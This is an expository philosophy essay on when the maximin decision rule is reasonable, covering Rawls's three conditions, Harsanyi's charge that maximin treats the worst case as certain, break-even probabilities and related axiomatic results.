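# When maximin is reasonable, and whether its conditions presuppose judgments of likelihood

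## What does maximin tell you to do, and what counts as a likelihood judgment?

Maximin is a rule for choosing between options when the chooser does not know how they will turn out. Someone who follows it compares the worst possible outcome of each option and picks the option whose worst outcome is best. (The name is short for "maximise the minimum".) The rule does not use probabilities, which makes it attractive when nobody can supply them, but suspect to people who think a sensible choice has to depend on how likely things are. The philosopher John Rawls held in 1971 that the rule is reasonable only under special conditions, and he named three. The economist John Harsanyi criticised Rawls in 1975, arguing that following maximin amounts to treating the worst case as certain. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner later turned Rawls's conditions into a version of the precautionary principle, the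 idea that people should guard against serious harms before anyone has proved that the harms will happen. It is disputed whether anyone can tell that the conditions hold without first judging how likely things are.

### Options, states and outcomes

Decision theorists usually set out a choice as a table. Each row is an option, each column is a possible state of the world that the chooser does not control, and each cell holds the outcome of taking that option in that state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a person deciding whether to bring an umbrella when it may or may not rain. With the umbrella, the person ends up dry but encumbered in either state. Without it, the person ends up wet if it rains, and dry and unencumbered if it doesn't. Maximin favours the umbrella for anyone who would rather carry one than get wet, whatever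 the weather forecast.

Gardiner, writing in 2006, used a choice with higher stakes:

| | Better outcome | Worse outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | $100 | being shot |
| Option B | $50 | a slap on the wrist |

The worst outcome under A is being shot and the worst under B is a slap on the wrist, so maximin selects B. The columns are not quite states, because Gardiner leaves out what would have to happen in the world for the gun to go off or the slap to land. A chooser following maximin doesn't need that information, only the worst outcome in each row and a ranking of outcomes. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains, the ranking need only show, for any two outcomes, which is better or whether they are equally good. How much worse a bullet is than a slap does not matter. The size of the prize doesn't matter either, so maximin would still select B if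 the $100 were $100 million.

Expected utility, the main rival, takes more to work out. It is the value of an option's outcomes, each weighted by its probability and added up:

expected utility = (probability of outcome 1 × its value) + (probability of outcome 2 × its value) + …

Suppose a chooser values the $100 at 100, the $50 at 50, the slap at −1 and being shot at −1,000,000. If A carries a one in ten million chance of being shot, and B will almost certainly lead to the slap, then A has the higher expected utility, at about 99.9 against about −1 for B. If the chance of being shot is instead one in a thousand, A's expected utility is about −900. B's can never be lower than −1, so expected utility now favours B, which maximin selects in both cases.

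The values in such a sum have to carry more information than a ranking does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with two even-chance gambles, one paying 2 or 4 and the other 0 or 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second gamble's average to 5. So a chooser needs to know how far apart the outcomes are in value, and the standard way to find out uses probabilities again. Someone who is indifferent between a holiday in Bangkok and a three-quarters chance of Cardiff with a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam places Bangkok three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

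Nobody in this debate thinks maximin is right for every decision. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with two options, one worth 7 in the first scenario and 6 in the second, the other worth 15 and 5. Maximin selects the first option because its worst outcome is one point better. If the chooser knew that the first scenario had a probability of 0.99, the options' expected utilities would be 6.99 and 14.9, and choosing the first would look absurd.

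Maximin came from statistics. The mathematician Abraham Wald set out its counterpart for losses, "minimax", in a 1939 paper. Schneeweiss recounts in *Abraham Wald* (2005) that this paper already contained the main concepts of modern decision theory. Wald developed the full theory in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). Under that theory, a statistician can choose the procedure whose largest expected loss is smallest. Rawls brought maximin into political philosophy with *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know what place in it they would occupy, and argued that maximin suits such a choice.

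### Risk and Knightian uncertainty

Whether a chooser can work out expected utilities depends on what the chooser knows. Under risk, the chooser knows the probabilities of the outcomes, as at a roulette table. Under Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, the chooser knows what the outcomes might be but cannot assign probabilities to them. John Maynard Keynes gave the example of the price of copper twenty years ahead.

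Pure cases of risk are rarer than textbooks suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) confines them to idealised devices such as dice and coins that everyone takes to be fair. Outside those cases, even a person who acts on a definite estimate is not fully certain that it is right, so treating the decision as one under risk is a simplification, though often a useful one. A failure rate comes close to a known probability when it is drawn from a machine part's long service record, but not when it is an expert's guess about a new kind of part.

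Writers use "uncertainty" and "ignorance" less consistently. Many also use "uncertainty" for cases of partial information, such as a forecast that puts the probability of rain tomorrow between 0.1 and 0.4. Some reserve "ignorance" for cases with no probabilistic information, while others use it for cases where the chooser cannot even list the outcomes. Cases of partial information are easy to mistake for cases without probabilities because the forecaster has no single number for rain. But the forecaster has still judged that the probability of rain is above 0.1.

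Two other states of mind can be mistaken for Knightian uncertainty. One is being reasonably confident that an event will not happen, which differs from having no reasonable degree of confidence that it will. Someone with that confidence has a view about the event's likelihood and can use it in an expected-utility calculation, at least a rough one. The other is believing that the odds are fifty-fifty. Taken literally, "fifty-fifty" assigns a probability of exactly one half, which is as definite as any other probability, though people often say it to mean that they have no idea.

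### Four grades of likelihood judgment

The forecaster's interval shows that a person can hold views about likelihood without assigning a single probability. The term *likelihood judgment* covers four kinds of view.

| Kind of judgment | Everyday example |
|---|---|
| Something is possible | The last bus might not come. |
| Something is likelier than something else | The bus is likelier to be late than early. |
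| Something's probability exceeds some level | There is more than a one in ten chance that the bus will be late. |
| Something has a particular probability | The chance that the bus will be late is 30%. |

These claims differ in strength. Anyone who puts the chance of a late bus at 30% must accept that it is above 10%, and anyone who thinks it is above 10% must accept that a late bus is possible. Neither inference holds in reverse. In a fair lottery with ten million tickets and one prize, each ticket could win, but its chance is only one in ten million. So "possible" does not entail "above 1%", or above any other positive threshold, since a large enough lottery would give each ticket a lower chance.

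Comparisons do not fit neatly on this ladder. A strict comparison entails that the likelier event is possible, because nothing is less likely than the impossible. But it does not entail any particular level of probability. A person may be quite sure that a house is likelier to be hit by lightning than by a meteorite, and have no idea of the probability of either. Nor does a level entail a comparison. Someone who knows that the bus has more than a one in ten chance of being late may not know whether the train is likelier to be late.

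However, comparing an event with one of known probability, such as a run of coin tosses, can put a numerical bound on its likelihood. Someone who thinks a flood likelier than ten heads in a row from a fair coin has in effect put its probability above 1 in 1,024. If they also think it less likely than nine heads in a row, they have put it below 1 in 512. The statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that if a person's comparisons are complete and consistent, and the world contains events of arbitrarily small probability, such as long runs of coin tosses, then exactly one assignment of numerical probabilities fits all the comparisons. So "war is likelier than plague" is compatible with Knightian uncertainty about both, but "war is likelier than a coin landing heads" is incompatible with at least the pure form of Knightian uncertainty, because it puts the probability of war above one half.

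### Needing a judgment and seeming to have one

Suppose one commuter carries an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 30%, and another carries one every day. The first commuter can't apply the rule without judging whether the chance of rain is above 30%, so that rule presupposes a judgment of likelihood, while the second commuter's rule does not. A neighbour who sees the second commuter set off with an umbrella under a blue sky could still accurately say that this person behaves as if rain were likely.

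Discussions of maximin often confuse the claim that a chooser must hold some likelihood judgment before applying the rule with the claim that an observer can describe the resulting choice as if the chooser held one. Harsanyi's charge that a maximin chooser treats the worst case as certain can be read as either claim.

Mathematical results support the as-if claim. Savage proved that if a person's preferences among options satisfy certain axioms, we can assign probabilities and values so that the person always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. Wald (1947) proved a related result in statistics. *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* showed that, under weak conditions, for any procedure a statistician might use, there is another that does at least as well whatever the truth is and is optimal for some assignment of prior probabilities. Milton Friedman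 went further and rejected Knight's distinction, arguing that economists may treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event.

Such a description does not by itself show how likely the chooser thinks each outcome is. Suppose someone picks B in Gardiner's example, and the observer assumes that this person expects B to yield the $50. With the values used earlier, the choice fits expected utility only if the person puts the chance of being shot under A at one in 20,000 or more. But the observer supplied those values. If the observer instead values being shot at minus one billion, the same choice fits any chance above one in 20 million. A single choice never settles what probabilities the person assigns, and in some versions of the theory even a lifetime of choices would not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in Richard Jeffrey's version, two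 sets of probabilities can fit the same preferences and still rank events differently by likelihood.

Sometimes no assignment of probabilities fits a person's preferences. Daniel Ellsberg offered people bets on the colour of a ball drawn from one of two urns, one with a known mixture of two colours and the other with an unknown mixture. The *Decision under Uncertainty survey* (2019) reports that people tended to prefer the known urn whichever colour they were betting on. If the known urn is half red and half black, preferring it for a bet on red suggests that the person thinks red has less than an even chance in the unknown urn, and preferring it for a bet on black suggests the same about black. Both cannot be true, because the ball must be red or black, so the two probabilities must add up to one.

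According to Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, philosophers typically regard probabilities and utilities as psychologically real, while economists regard them as only representations of preferences. On the economists' reading, a probability attributed to the person who picked B is not meant to report a belief that guided the choice, whereas on the philosophers' reading it is, and so it needs evidence beyond the choice itself. On either reading, an observer's ability to produce a number is no reason to rely on it. Jon Elster, a social theorist, observed that one could certainly extract from a political scientist a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but doubted that anyone would consider acting on it.

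Maximin presupposes judgments about what is possible, because somebody has to fill in the table, and entering an outcome means judging it possible. If someone also enters "shot by a passer-by" under option B, the two worst outcomes tie and maximin no longer favours B. Wald's theory takes the list of hypotheses that might be true as given, so someone must draw it up before the calculation starts. After that, the procedure requires no judgment of how likely anything is, whether as a comparison, a level or a number.

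Rawls and Gardiner, however, recommend maximin only under certain conditions, and choosers may need to know more to tell whether those conditions hold than to apply the rule. Under pure Knightian uncertainty, they cannot assign a probability or even judge that it exceeds some level, so they could not use a condition that required either. They could still use one that required only judging that an outcome is possible, or comparing the likelihood of two events whose probabilities are unknown. How strong a likelihood judgment, if any, do the conditions require?

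## Does following maximin mean acting as if the worst case were certain?

Rawls's conditions would matter much less if Harsanyi were right that following maximin means acting as if the worst case were certain. Anyone using the rule would then behave as if they had made that judgment of likelihood, no matter what conditions were placed on its use.

### The job in Chicago

*Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (Harsanyi 1975) describes a New Yorker with two job offers. One is a tedious, badly paid job in New York. The other is an interesting, well-paid job in Chicago, but it starts the next day, so the New Yorker would have to fly there, and the plane might crash.

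| | The plane crashes | The plane doesn't crash |
|---|---|---|
| New York job | poor job, alive | poor job, alive |
| Chicago job | dead | excellent job, alive |

The worst outcome of accepting the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, and the worst outcome of accepting the New York job is having a poor job. Maximin therefore selects New York, no matter how unlikely a crash is or how good the Chicago job is. Harsanyi thought this highly irrational. He wrote that anyone who took maximin seriously could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married, because any of these might end in disaster.

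That last charge is overstated. The job example works because Harsanyi assumes that the New Yorker has no chance of dying soon from anything but a plane crash. If a gas leak at home might also kill him, death is the worst outcome with either job, and maximin favours neither. Nor does maximin forbid someone who might die indoors from crossing the street. It ranks going out and staying in equally, though this is not much more helpful as advice than forbidding one of them.

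His underlying complaint is about continuity. Suppose the chance of a crash falls from one in a thousand to one in a million and then to one in a billion. Maximin selects New York every time. If the chance then falls to zero, the crash column drops out of the table and maximin selects Chicago. So the choice changes when the chance falls by only one in a billion, even though it stayed the same when the chance fell by almost one in a thousand.

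But the New Yorker in this story can judge that a crash is very unlikely. Someone who recommends maximin only to people who cannot make such judgments need not recommend the New York job. To rebut that more careful position, Harsanyi had to argue that nobody can really choose without probabilities.

### A bet on an election

Harsanyi's second example is a choice between two free bets. One pays $100 if candidate X wins the next election, the other pays $100 if X does not win, and each pays nothing otherwise. Refusing both would be irrational, since some chance of $100 is better than none. Harsanyi infers that if you bet on X, you implicitly give X at least a one-half chance of winning, and if you bet against X, at most one half. Either way, you have in effect chosen a subjective probability, a degree of belief that need not rest on any recorded frequency.

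Harsanyi then applied the same reasoning to maximin. He argued that people who follow the rule act as if the worst possibility had a probability of "one (or nearly one)", even if they never think about probabilities. In Rawls's use of the rule, people who choose a society without knowing their place in it behave as if they were almost sure to end up worst off, and Harsanyi could see no justification for that. He preferred to give them an equal chance of occupying each place, so that in a society of a million people the chance of being the worst off would be one in a million. He added that people who choose by maximin are still responsible for a foolish decision, even if they never assigned any probabilities.

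He was right about responsibility, because a bad decision does the same harm however the person reached it. The inference from bets to beliefs is weaker. It assumes that people take whichever bet has the higher expected utility, but somebody who has never heard of X may just take the bet that came first. Maximin wouldn't favor either bet, because the worst outcome of both is winning nothing. An observer who inferred a probability from that tie would infer that X has a one-half chance of winning. The observer couldn't infer that the worst case is certain, because the worst case is X losing for a bet on X and X winning for a bet against X.

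Harsanyi also attacked maximin as a principle for distributing goods. He imagined a doctor with enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia, one otherwise healthy and the other dying of cancer, and objected that the principle would require giving the drug to the dying patient. Examples like this do not bear on what a maximin chooser believes. Rawls (1974) insisted in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* that maximin as a standard of fair distribution and maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty are "two very different things".

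### What one cautious choice reveals

How high a probability can an observer infer from a cautious choice? Suppose a safe option yields a guaranteed minimum, m, whatever happens. A risky option yields m + g if things go well and m − L if they go badly, where g is the gain and L the loss compared with the safe option. If p is the probability that things go badly, then:

expected utility of the risky option = (1 − p)(m + g) + p(m − L) = m + (1 − p)g − pL

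The safe option's expected utility is m, so it comes out ahead when pL is greater than (1 − p)g. Rearranging gives:

p > g / (g + L)

The right-hand side is the *break-even probability*, at which the two options have equal expected utility.

Suppose the New Yorker values the excellent job at 100, the poor job at 60 and death at −10,000. Then g is 40 and L is 10,060, so the break-even probability is 40/10,100, or about 0.4%. If the New Yorker maximises expected utility and takes the New York job, an observer can conclude only that they put the chance of a crash at about 0.4% or more. Although that would greatly overestimate the risk of a scheduled flight, it is still far from certainty.

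The figure rises if the New Yorker keeps refusing as the Chicago job gets better:

| Value of the Chicago job | Gain over the New York job (g) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 0.4% |
| 10,120 | 10,060 | 50% |
| 90,600 | 90,540 | 90% |
| 996,000 | 995,940 | 99% |

Maximin selects New York in every row, and would do so in any row added below. For any crash probability below one, expected utility favours flying if the Chicago job is valuable enough. So if the gain can grow without limit, only a crash probability of one is consistent with refusing every time. Harsanyi's claim is therefore much more plausible about a person who would follow the rule however large the gain than about a person who has made one cautious choice.

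Rawls saw the same difficulty. Rawls, in the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (1999), considered a series of tables in which one option yields either 0 or n and the other yields either 1/n or 1:

| | Bad state | Good state |
|---|---|---|
| Risky option | 0 | n |
| Cautious option | 1/n | 1 |

Maximin always selects the cautious option, because its worst outcome is 1/n and the other option's is 0. As n grows, the chooser gives up a larger gain to avoid a smaller loss. If the numbers are utilities, choosing the riskier option gains n − 1 in the better case and loses 1/n in the worse case. The two options therefore break even when the probability of the worse case is two thirds for n = 2, about 98.9% for n = 10 and about 99.99% for n = 100. Rawls accepted that caution becomes irrational at some point as n grows, even if it is reasonable for small n.

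How far the series can go depends on what the chooser cares about. If the New Yorker would value even the best job at no more than 100, g never exceeds 40. This person could turn down every job in Chicago for a lifetime without showing that they put the probability of a crash above 0.4%. A worse loss would lower that figure, as it did in Gardiner's example.

An observer can work out a break-even probability without knowing the chooser's beliefs, but to use it, the chooser must judge whether a crash is more or less likely than 0.4%. The legal scholar Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, suggests that regulators use break-even analysis when they can put bounds on what they don't know. A New Yorker who thinks the chance of a crash is between 1% and 5% knows enough to decide to stay at home, while one who faces pure Knightian uncertainty can't use the calculation.

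### When no probability fits the choice

Suppose the person who offered the election bets adds a third offer, a sure payment whoever wins. The utilities are 10 for the $100, 4 for the sure payment, and 0 for winning nothing.

| | X wins | X does not win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on X | 10 | 0 |
| Bet against X | 0 | 10 |
| Sure payment | 4 | 4 |

Maximin selects the sure payment. If q is the probability that X wins, the bet on X has an expected utility of 10q and the bet against X has an expected utility of 10(1 − q). These add up to 10, so at least one bet is always worth 5 or more. The sure payment is worth only 4, so no value of q makes it the best choice. Taken literally, then, Harsanyi's claim is false, since a person who follows maximin here is not acting as if X were certain or nearly certain to win, or as if X had any other chance of winning.

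If the chooser may toss a coin to decide between the two bets, and values the toss at its average payoff, then the toss is worth 5 whoever wins. Maximin therefore selects it over the sure payment, and a probability of one half fits that choice. Wald's theorem leads us to expect something like this, but one half is still far from certainty.

Harsanyi could reply that maximin choosers treat each option's worst outcome as certain when they consider that option. On that reading both bets are worth 0 and the sure payment is worth 4, which does match the choice. But it also makes the election result depend on how the person bets, as if an enemy would see the bet before fixing the vote. Rawls similarly compared his principles of justice to those people would choose for a society in which their enemy will assign them their place. But he did not think the choosers believe in such an enemy. He wrote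 that they "should not reason from false premises" and that lacking information is different from being misinformed.

A person can be pessimistic in this way without imagining an enemy. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (Buchak 2023) discusses one basis for worst-case reasoning called ambiguity aversion, in which people who cannot settle on precise probabilities decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. Suppose someone can say only that X's chance of winning is between 30% and 70%, and judges each option by whichever end of the range is worse for it. Each bet is then worth 3, so the person prefers the sure payment, although they regard neither result as certain. If the range widens to 0% to 100%, this way of choosing becomes maximin.

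### The charge of infinite risk aversion

Economists made a related charge that concerns attitudes to risk rather than strange beliefs. They argued that maximin makes sense only for people with unlimited risk aversion. Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, described concern with the worst outcome as an extreme form of risk aversion and showed how maximin emerges as risk aversion grows without limit.

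His method replaces each outcome's positive value U with −1/U^a, where a is above zero. Better outcomes still get higher numbers, but as a increases, bad outcomes pull the average down more. For example, suppose a person has an even chance of 100 or 50 and could swap it for a sure 60. The table gives the sure amount that this person would consider exactly as good as the gamble.

| Degree of risk aversion (a) | Sure amount as good as the gamble |
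|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7 |
| 4 | 58.6 |
| 10 | 53.6 |
| 100 | 50.3 |

At a = 1 the person prefers the gamble to the sure 60, but at a = 4 they prefer the sure 60. As a rises further, the value of the gamble falls towards 50, its worst outcome, even though the probabilities stay at one half. So the same caution can come from thinking that the bad outcome is nearly certain or from intensely disliking the risk of it, and we cannot tell which from the choices alone.

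Arrow's approach can also account for the sure payment in the election example. An observer who knows only the person's choice could raise the payment's utility from 4 to 6, and the choice would then be consistent with an even chance of X winning. But this explains the choice by what the person wants rather than what the person expects, so it doesn't help Harsanyi.

The economist Richard Musgrave objected in 1974 that infinite risk aversion is unlikely, because even when much is at stake people would often accept a lower guaranteed minimum for larger gains. Rawls (1974), in *Reply to Alexander and Musgrave*, answered that risk aversion enters his theory "as a consequence, not as an assumption". He argued that people's situation gives them reason to be cautious, rather than assuming that they are timid.

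Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, separates caution from both belief and desire. In her theory, people have probabilities, utilities and also an attitude to how much the worse possibilities should count. She considers someone deciding whether to leave a dull job, worth 4, for a start-up:

| What happens to the start-up | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| It fails | 0.2 | 1 |
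| It does moderately well | 0.5 | 4 |
| It does very well | 0.29 | 6 |
| It does amazingly well | 0.01 | 7 |

The start-up's expected utility is 4.01, slightly more than the dull job's. Buchak calculates that figure by starting with the worst outcome and adding the possible gains. The person is sure of at least 1, and has an 80% chance of getting 3 more, a 30% chance of a further 2, and a 1% chance of a final 1. A cautious person might weight each extra benefit by less than its probability, for example by the probability squared. The start-up is then worth 1 + (0.64 × 3) + (0.09 × 2) + (0.0001 × 1), or about 3.1, and the person keeps the dull job. In the most extreme case, benefits that are not guaranteed get no weight, so the start-up is worth only 1, the value of its worst outcome. This is maximin, and the person who follows it still believes that the company has only a 20% chance of failing.

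Buchak thinks a person can still be too cautious. She describes someone who always stays at home because driving might lead to an accident, and so misses many good things. Such a person may be coherent but is unreasonable, because they give too much importance to the worst case. This seems to me a fairer criticism of the New Yorker than Harsanyi's, because it doesn't assume the New Yorker has mistaken beliefs about planes.

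Sunstein rejects the charge of infinite risk aversion for cases of pure Knightian uncertainty, because the charge assumes that choices reveal probabilities and therefore that there was no real uncertainty. He grants that an observer can read probabilities into almost any behaviour, including his two Labradors' decisions about cars, strangers and mysterious noises, but argues that this doesn't mean the dogs never face uncertainty. He also quotes Elster's warning about subjective probabilities, that "we should not conclude that one ought rationally to act upon them".

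Sunstein concedes that the charge has force when people can put a low upper limit on the probability of the worst case. Suppose the New Yorker knows only that the chance of a crash is between 0.02% and 0.05%. Even 0.05% is only about an eighth of the break-even probability, so expected utility favours Chicago throughout the range, but maximin still selects New York.

His reply with Elster blocks the inference from what a person chooses to what they believe or ought to believe. It does less to answer the worry raised by Rawls's series of tables. When n is a million, following maximin means passing up a possible million to avoid losing a millionth, which looks foolish even to someone with no idea how likely either state is.

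### The appeal to axioms

Harsanyi also had a more general argument, based on results like Savage's. He quoted two of the axioms, which he called rationality postulates: anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C, and a more valuable prize is better than a less valuable one at the same probability.

Maximin satisfies the requirement about A, B and C because it ranks every option by its worst outcome. It can fail the requirement about prizes, but only because it produces ties. For example, it ranks a bet that pays $200 if a coin lands heads equal to one that pays $100 on heads, since both pay nothing on tails. An amended rule, lexicographic maximin, breaks such ties by comparing the next-worst outcomes, so it selects the $200 bet.

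The deeper conflict concerns postulates that Harsanyi did not quote, describing them as more technical but equally compelling. The mathematician Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, had studied rules for choice under uncertainty by means of axioms, and the economist Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, set out Milnor's conditions alongside some new ones. One of them, column linearity, requires that adding the same amount of utility to every option in one state should not change the choice. Maximin violates it:

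| | Rain | Dry | Dry, with 3 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Option B | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Without the bonus, the worst outcomes are 1 for A and 2 for B, so maximin selects B. With it, they are 4 for A and 2 for B, so maximin selects A. The expected-utility ranking never switches like this, because the bonus raises both options by the same amount. A defender of maximin can answer that the bonus matters because it changes the worst possible outcome from dry weather after choosing A to rain after choosing B.

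If the defender rejects column linearity, they can keep the condition that splitting a state into two should make no difference when every option has the same outcome in both parts. Suppose A yields 4 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, and B yields 2.5 either way. Someone who treats the states as equally likely values A at 2 and chooses B. If they list morning rain and afternoon rain as separate states, A's average rises to about 2.7 and they switch to A, although nothing about the weather has changed. Maximin selects B both times. Maskin thought this condition captures complete ignorance better than any other on his list.

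He also reported two of Milnor's theorems. By the first, maximin is the only rule that satisfies the condition about splitting states and a handful of others, including continuity. Continuity here concerns small changes in outcomes, whereas Harsanyi's complaint was about small changes in probability. By the second, if column linearity replaces the conditions on splitting, continuity and mixtures of options, the only rule left is to treat all states as equally likely. So the second set of axioms, too, leads to equal probabilities rather than a near-certain worst case.

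The tie-breaking version of maximin treats the bets for and against X as equally good until someone divides "X does not win" into two ways X can lose, and then it favours the bet against X. This version avoids the problem with prizes but violates the condition about splitting states.

Savage's theorem cannot show that people who follow maximin act as if they assigned probabilities, because it applies only to people who satisfy its postulates, and maximin choosers don't. Harsanyi can still argue that they should satisfy them. His best evidence is the Chicago job, where following maximin is a bad choice for someone who knows that a crash is very unlikely. He held that maximin is reasonable only where it more or less agrees with expected utility. Rawls agreed that maximin is a poor general guide and defended it only for special cases, where he thought there was good reason to set aside both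 the likelihoods and the larger gains.

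## Under what conditions did Rawls think maximin reasonable?

In section 26 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls described three features of a situation that make maximin plausible. The rule ignores how likely the outcomes are, so his first condition is that the chooser has some reason for "sharply discounting estimates of these probabilities", such as that knowledge of the likelihoods is impossible or "at best extremely insecure". Rawls thought people should be especially sceptical of probability calculations when making a fundamental decision that they will have to justify to others, but he allowed that they might have to rely on them if they had no other way to decide.

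Maximin also ignores everything an option offers beyond its worst outcome. Rawls's second condition is therefore that the chooser cares "very little, if anything," for gains above the guaranteed minimum, the worst outcome of the option that maximin selects. The third is that the rejected options have outcomes "that one can hardly accept", since without such grave risks the chooser would have little reason to be cautious.

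Rawls took these conditions from the economist William Fellner, who set them out in *Probability and Profit* (1965). He treated them as matters of degree. He wrote that they work best in combination, and that the clearest case for maximin is one in which all three hold to the highest degree.

### Two tables

Rawls illustrated maximin with three possible decisions, each of which can turn out in three ways depending on circumstances outside the chooser's control. The figures are gains and losses in hundreds of dollars.

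| | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision 1 | −7 | 8 | 12 |
| Decision 2 | −8 | 7 | 14 |
| Decision 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 |

The revised edition prints −5 as the first entry for decision 3. This must be a misprint, because Rawls writes in his commentary that the worst outcome of that decision is a gain of $500. Maximin selects decision 3 with either figure, but the misprint greatly affects when decision 3 has the highest expected gain. If circumstances 2 and 3 are equally likely, the probability of circumstance 1 must be above about 21% with the correct figure, and above 60% with −5.

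The entries are sums of money, so the table does not show how much the chooser cares about them. Suppose a tenant with no savings owes $500 in rent, and her landlord will evict her tonight if she doesn't pay. She has no idea which circumstance will occur. Decision 3 guarantees the rent, while either of the others might leave her homeless and in debt. A few hundred dollars more would help, but would matter much less to her, so maximin is a good rule for her to follow. A rich investor facing the same table could easily afford to lose $800, so the third condition fails, and the investor has no particular reason to put the guaranteed $500 first.

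The conditions also explain why maximin looks worse as n grows in Rawls's series of tables. For n = 10, maximin gives up 9 in the good state to gain 0.1 in the bad one. The first condition may well hold, since Rawls gave no information about which state is likelier. But the second fails because, if the numbers are utilities, the difference between 1 and 10 matters ninety times as much to the chooser as the difference between 0 and 0.1. The third probably fails too, because an outcome only 0.1 below a tolerable minimum is unlikely to be intolerable.

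So not knowing the probabilities isn't enough to make maximin reasonable. Anyone who defended the rule on the basis of ignorance alone would have to take the cautious option for every n. Rawls answered differently because he was defending a principle for distributing goods in society. He argued that such extreme trade-offs would not arise in a society with equal liberties and open positions, where raising the prospects of the better off would also help the worst off. That may be true of society, but it wouldn't help someone who faced one of these tables in another setting.

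### The original position

Rawls needed the conditions for his argument about which principles people would choose for their society without knowing their place in it. He called this imagined situation the original position, and the people in it the parties. Behind a "veil of ignorance", they know general facts about economics and psychology, but not their own talents or what they want from life. Their main choice is between Rawls's two principles of justice and the principle of average utility, which requires institutions to maximize average well-being.

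Rawls's first principle guarantees everyone the same basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience. His second requires fair equality of opportunity and permits inequalities in income and power only when they benefit the worst off. He called this last requirement the *difference principle*. The liberties come first, so society may not restrict them to make people richer.

Rawls held that this choice meets all three conditions. Behind the veil, the parties do not know the likelihoods. His principles guarantee a satisfactory minimum, and people who give priority to liberty would not want to endanger it for more income. But average utility might lead to institutions that the parties would find intolerable. Some critics of utilitarianism have claimed that it could justify slavery or serfdom if the benefits to others were large enough. Rawls used this claim only as an illustration and said he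 did not need to settle whether it was true. In the first edition he also declined to consider how likely the conditions needed for such outcomes were. He seems to have thought it enough that the parties could not rule them out.

According to Rawls, the parties can't list the possible circumstances, let alone foresee how each option would turn out in every one. Because they could not fill in a table and look for the lowest entry in each row, Rawls claimed only "a relation to the maximin rule". The parties can still compare what the principles guarantee. His first principle protects liberty whatever their society turns out to be like, whereas the principle of average utility protects it only when that raises the average.

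### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi's preferred assumption, that people have an equal chance of occupying each place in society, leads to a different principle. Suppose they must choose between two societies of three people:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society A | 12 | 11 | 1 | 8 |
| Society B | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |

Someone with a one-third chance of being each person has an expected utility of (12 + 11 + 1)/3, or 8, from joining A and 6 from joining B. These equal the average utilities of the two societies, as they would in a society of any size, because multiplying each person's utility by 1/n and adding the products gives the average. People who assume an equal chance of being anyone and maximise expected utility therefore choose the principle of average utility. Maximin selects B, because the worst-off person has 5 there and 1 in A.

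In *Uncertainty behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Kurtulmus calls Harsanyi's veil "thin" and Rawls's "thick", because only Rawls's hides people's chances of being any particular person. Both veils prevent people from favouring themselves. Derek Parfit objected that Rawls had no good reason to hide these chances, since people who thought they had an equal chance of being anyone would be just as impartial.

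Rawls replied to the equal-chance argument that nothing the parties know about their society supports the equal chances. They rest on the *principle of insufficient reason*, which treats possibilities as equally probable when there is no evidence favouring one over another. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used it to argue that someone drawing from one of two urns, without knowing which, should start by treating the urns as equally likely. Rawls rejected this reasoning for a choice as serious as the one in the original position. He required a probability to have "an objective basis", by which he meant knowledge of particular facts or at least reasonable beliefs. He did not require recorded frequencies, but there had to be some grounds for estimating the strength of the tendencies that affect the outcome.

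He also described what such grounds would look like. The economist Francis Edgeworth had argued that self-interested people would accept a policy of maximising utility on every occasion, because each would probably come out ahead over time. That would be a fair assumption if political decisions were small and independent, and if people moved between social positions at random. Rawls thought real societies are nothing like this. If a country abolishes its tariffs on imported food, for example, landowners may lose and industrial workers may gain, and later decisions may never even this out.

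Parfit's objection still has some force, because Rawls invented the original position and could have told the parties that they had an equal chance of being anyone. They would then have had a basis for using that probability. Rawls needed a reason to withhold this information, and impartiality isn't one. This problem doesn't arise in real decisions, because nobody designed people's ignorance and they can ask directly whether they have any evidence about the chances.

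Even if the parties had an equal chance of being anyone, they would still need to know how likely different social circumstances were. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and the original position*, a handout for students, compares two passages from Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* he wrote that the parties can't assume an equal chance of being any particular person. In a later book he wrote that they can't estimate the probabilities of the social circumstances they might face. Suppose that average utility would lead to forced labour for a tenth of the population in some circumstances and for nobody in others. Under Harsanyi's assumption of an equal chance, each person has a 10% chance of forced labour in the first circumstances, but the parties still don't know how likely those circumstances are. To estimate that, they would have to apply the principle of insufficient reason again, which would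 be harder because social circumstances, unlike people, don't come in units that anyone can count.

### Choosing cautiously and distributing fairly

Rawls did not want the parties to ignore every probability. Gustafsson (2018), in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*, argues that Rawls meant to exclude only probabilities without an objective basis. Gustafsson acknowledges that some of Rawls's wording suggests otherwise. In 1971 Rawls wrote that the veil excludes "all but the vaguest knowledge of likelihoods", and in the revised edition he changed this to "all knowledge of likelihoods". But if the parties could not consider any probabilities, they could not assess how a principle distributes the risks people face in society.

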